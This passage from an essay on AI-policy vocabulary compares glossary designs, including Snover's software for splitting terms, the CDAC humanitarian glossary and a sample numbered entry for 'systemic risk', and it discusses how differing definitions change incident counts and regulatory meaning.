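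This is close to Chalmers's subscript gambit, except that a machine enforces it. It also catches cases where people think they agree but mean different things by the same term. Snover imagines lawmakers who all vote for "stronger oversight" and then spend two years arguing over whether that meant a kill switch or an audit.

A term has to pass four tests before Snover splits it.

1. More than one camp uses it.
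2. The camps use it fairly evenly, which Snover measures with Shannon entropy. This number is lowest when only one camp uses a word and highest when all the camps use it equally often.
3. Its meanings are far enough apart.
4. A person confirms the result.

"Compute" failed because the camps mean roughly the same thing by it, though they use it widely. When the software can't determine which sense a writer intended, it marks the word as ambiguous.

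These tests suit words that everyone uses, so they would probably exclude "gradual disempowerment" and "structural injustice", which are each used mostly in one community. They can show that people use a word in different senses, but are less likely to show that two communities have different names for the same idea.

Snover's entry for "risk" also shows how a glossary can add to the confusion. One of its three senses, "systemic_structural", means harm from concentrated power or from companies that capture a market. The label joins two words that most researchers use to mean different things, and its definition matches none of the three established senses of "systemic risk". The project openly marks most of its senses as Snover's own coinages and keeps a public-style log that would let others object to them.

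A ban also needs someone to enforce it. Software can stop an AI agent from writing "systemic risk" without a number, and a journal editor or standards committee could hold authors to the same rule, but nobody can enforce it on a minister giving a speech.

### Two professions, side by side

The CDAC Network's *SAFE AI glossary* is for aid workers and technologists who build AI tools together. In its opening example, an aid worker who hears "model" thinks of a prototype, and a data scientist who hears "protection" thinks of cybersecurity. For the aid worker, protection means keeping people safe from violence and abuse. If the two agreed to "build protection into the model", they could both be satisfied with the agreement and then do completely different work.

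In this design, both meanings count as correct, and each group learns how the other uses the term. This could work well for some of the five terms. Readers of an entry for "structural" might learn that AI safety researchers tend to think of competition between companies or states, while AI ethics researchers tend to think of inequality between groups. A bank supervisor might learn from an entry for "systemic risk" that an EU official who regulates AI is probably not using the term to talk about banks.

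Shared glossaries are harder to write for more than two groups, since comparing five vocabularies takes ten pairwise comparisons. Members of the same profession can also disagree about a term. AI safety researchers have at least three incompatible ideas of structural risk, so a single column for "what safety researchers mean" would be wrong about many of them.

HSCC's *AI Cyber Glossary*, written for American healthcare, has a similar format to the humanitarian glossary but a different purpose. It gives each term a basic and an advanced definition so that readers with different amounts of technical knowledge, such as a nurse and an engineer, get the same idea in more or less detail. The humanitarian glossary exists because its two groups start with different ideas.

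### Should there be one definition at all?

Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem". As Hacker and colleagues summarize it, lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists can each use sound methods and still reach conflicting accounts of systemic risk, which leaves regulators and platforms with no principled basis for making everyone accept one of them.

Suppose a social network deletes far more false posts before an election, but also deletes many true ones. A computer scientist who measures the spread of false claims would find that systemic risk had fallen, while a lawyer who measures interference with free speech would find that it had risen. Neither would be mistaken, and an official couldn't use more data to decide which of them had measured "the" systemic risk.

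Another argument against a single definition is that people can work together without one. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of how a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, worked in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They never agreed on what the work was for, but they built an important collection together.

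Star and Griesemer explained this partly by "boundary objects", which are loose enough for each group to use in its own way and definite enough for everyone to recognize. One was the map of California, which had the same outline whether it showed the collectors' trails and campsites or the biologists' zones of plant and animal life. The term "systemic risk" may be similarly useful when it brings bank supervisors and AI researchers to the same meeting.

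The museum relied on strict rules as well as loose ideas. The director told collectors exactly how to preserve each animal and record where and when they had caught it. A specimen without that information was of little use to the biologists, whatever the collector thought it was for.

Law and measurement both need strictly defined terms. Hacker and colleagues criticize the idea that people will know a systemic risk when they see one, because it gives little guidance to anyone who has to identify, measure or monitor such risks. They also report Palumbo's concern that a vague term gives officials a great deal of political discretion. A company that could be fined should be able to find out in advance what the law requires.

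Differing definitions of "incident" also produce different counts. Suppose that AI systems contribute to 100 events in a year, of which 40 harm someone and 60 are near misses. The AI Incident Database includes cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, so all 100 would count as incidents. Under the OECD's definitions, there would be 40 incidents and 60 hazards. If a government switched from the database's definition to the OECD's, its incident count would fall by 60% even though nothing had become safer.

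Both sides can have most of what they want, because each law or dataset needs one fixed meaning for a term, but different laws and datasets don't all need the same one. An official who has to choose that meaning still faces the convergence problem, and the choice will be partly political, though a glossary can at least make it visible.

Fixed wording doesn't always fix what a term covers, either, as the "moving target problem" in the AI Act shows.

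### A sample entry for "systemic risk"

The entry below uses numbered senses and forbids the bare term. Each test picks out what is distinctive about one sense.

| Sense | Meaning | Source | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systemic risk 1** (stability) | The risk that a whole system breaks down because failures spread or coincide | Kaufman and Scott (2003), for the breakdown of an entire system | If the worst happened, would a whole system stop working? |
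| **Systemic risk 2** (EU AI Act) | A large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models | Article 3(65) of the AI Act | Would the risk be much smaller if only less advanced models existed? |
| **Systemic risk 3** (deployment) | A risk arising from widespread use of AI across society and the economy | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Would the risk mostly disappear if only a few people used AI? |

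A "yes" means the sense may apply, and one risk can pass more than one test. The tests are shortcuts, so a company with duties under the AI Act would still have to check the rest of the definition, including the effect on the EU market.

Suppose a company announces that its new customer service model "adds no systemic risk". The model is cheap but less capable than the leading ones. Thousands of businesses are about to replace their call centers with it. They include most of a country's banks, which have kept enough staff to take over if the model fails.

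- **Sense 1:** the announcement is probably true, because a failure of the model would annoy customers but wouldn't bring down the banks.
- **Sense 2:** it is probably true here too, because older models could do the same work.
- **Sense 3:** it is probably false, because widespread use of the model threatens many jobs.

If the company had to write "adds no systemic risk 2", a journalist would know to ask about the other two senses. If the company leaves out the number, a reader can't tell from the entry which sense it meant. The reader can at best ask the company or treat the claim as ambiguous, as Snover's software does.

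The entry would need a date and regular updates, since the Report's experts publish new editions and lawmakers can amend the Act. It also leaves out some rarer uses, such as the one in the Digital Services Act, so a lawyer who works with both laws might want to add a fourth sense.

### Has any glossary changed how people write?

Organizations do copy from one another's glossaries. HITRUST, which certifies information security, took many of the AI definitions in its *Glossary additions* from NIST, mostly word for word. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, a US government agency, cites the EU-US list for "accountability". The 2024 EU-US list took its definition of "AI system" from the OECD, which fits what Sun and colleagues found about where official definitions come from.

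This shows that one official document can reuse another's definition, but not that researchers, journalists or politicians have started to use a word differently or misunderstand one another less. No study seems to have compared how people used a term before and after one of these glossaries came out. There would be little to compare for the five terms, since the main glossaries don't define them.

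Such a study would require fairly few resources. Suppose a new glossary defines "systemic risk" but not "structural risk". Before it appears, 20% of papers that use each term define it. Two years later, the figures are 35% for "systemic risk" and 32% for "structural risk". Writers have become more careful in general, so the glossary probably accounts for only about 3 points of the 15-point increase for "systemic risk". A researcher who looked only at that term would attribute the whole increase to the glossary.
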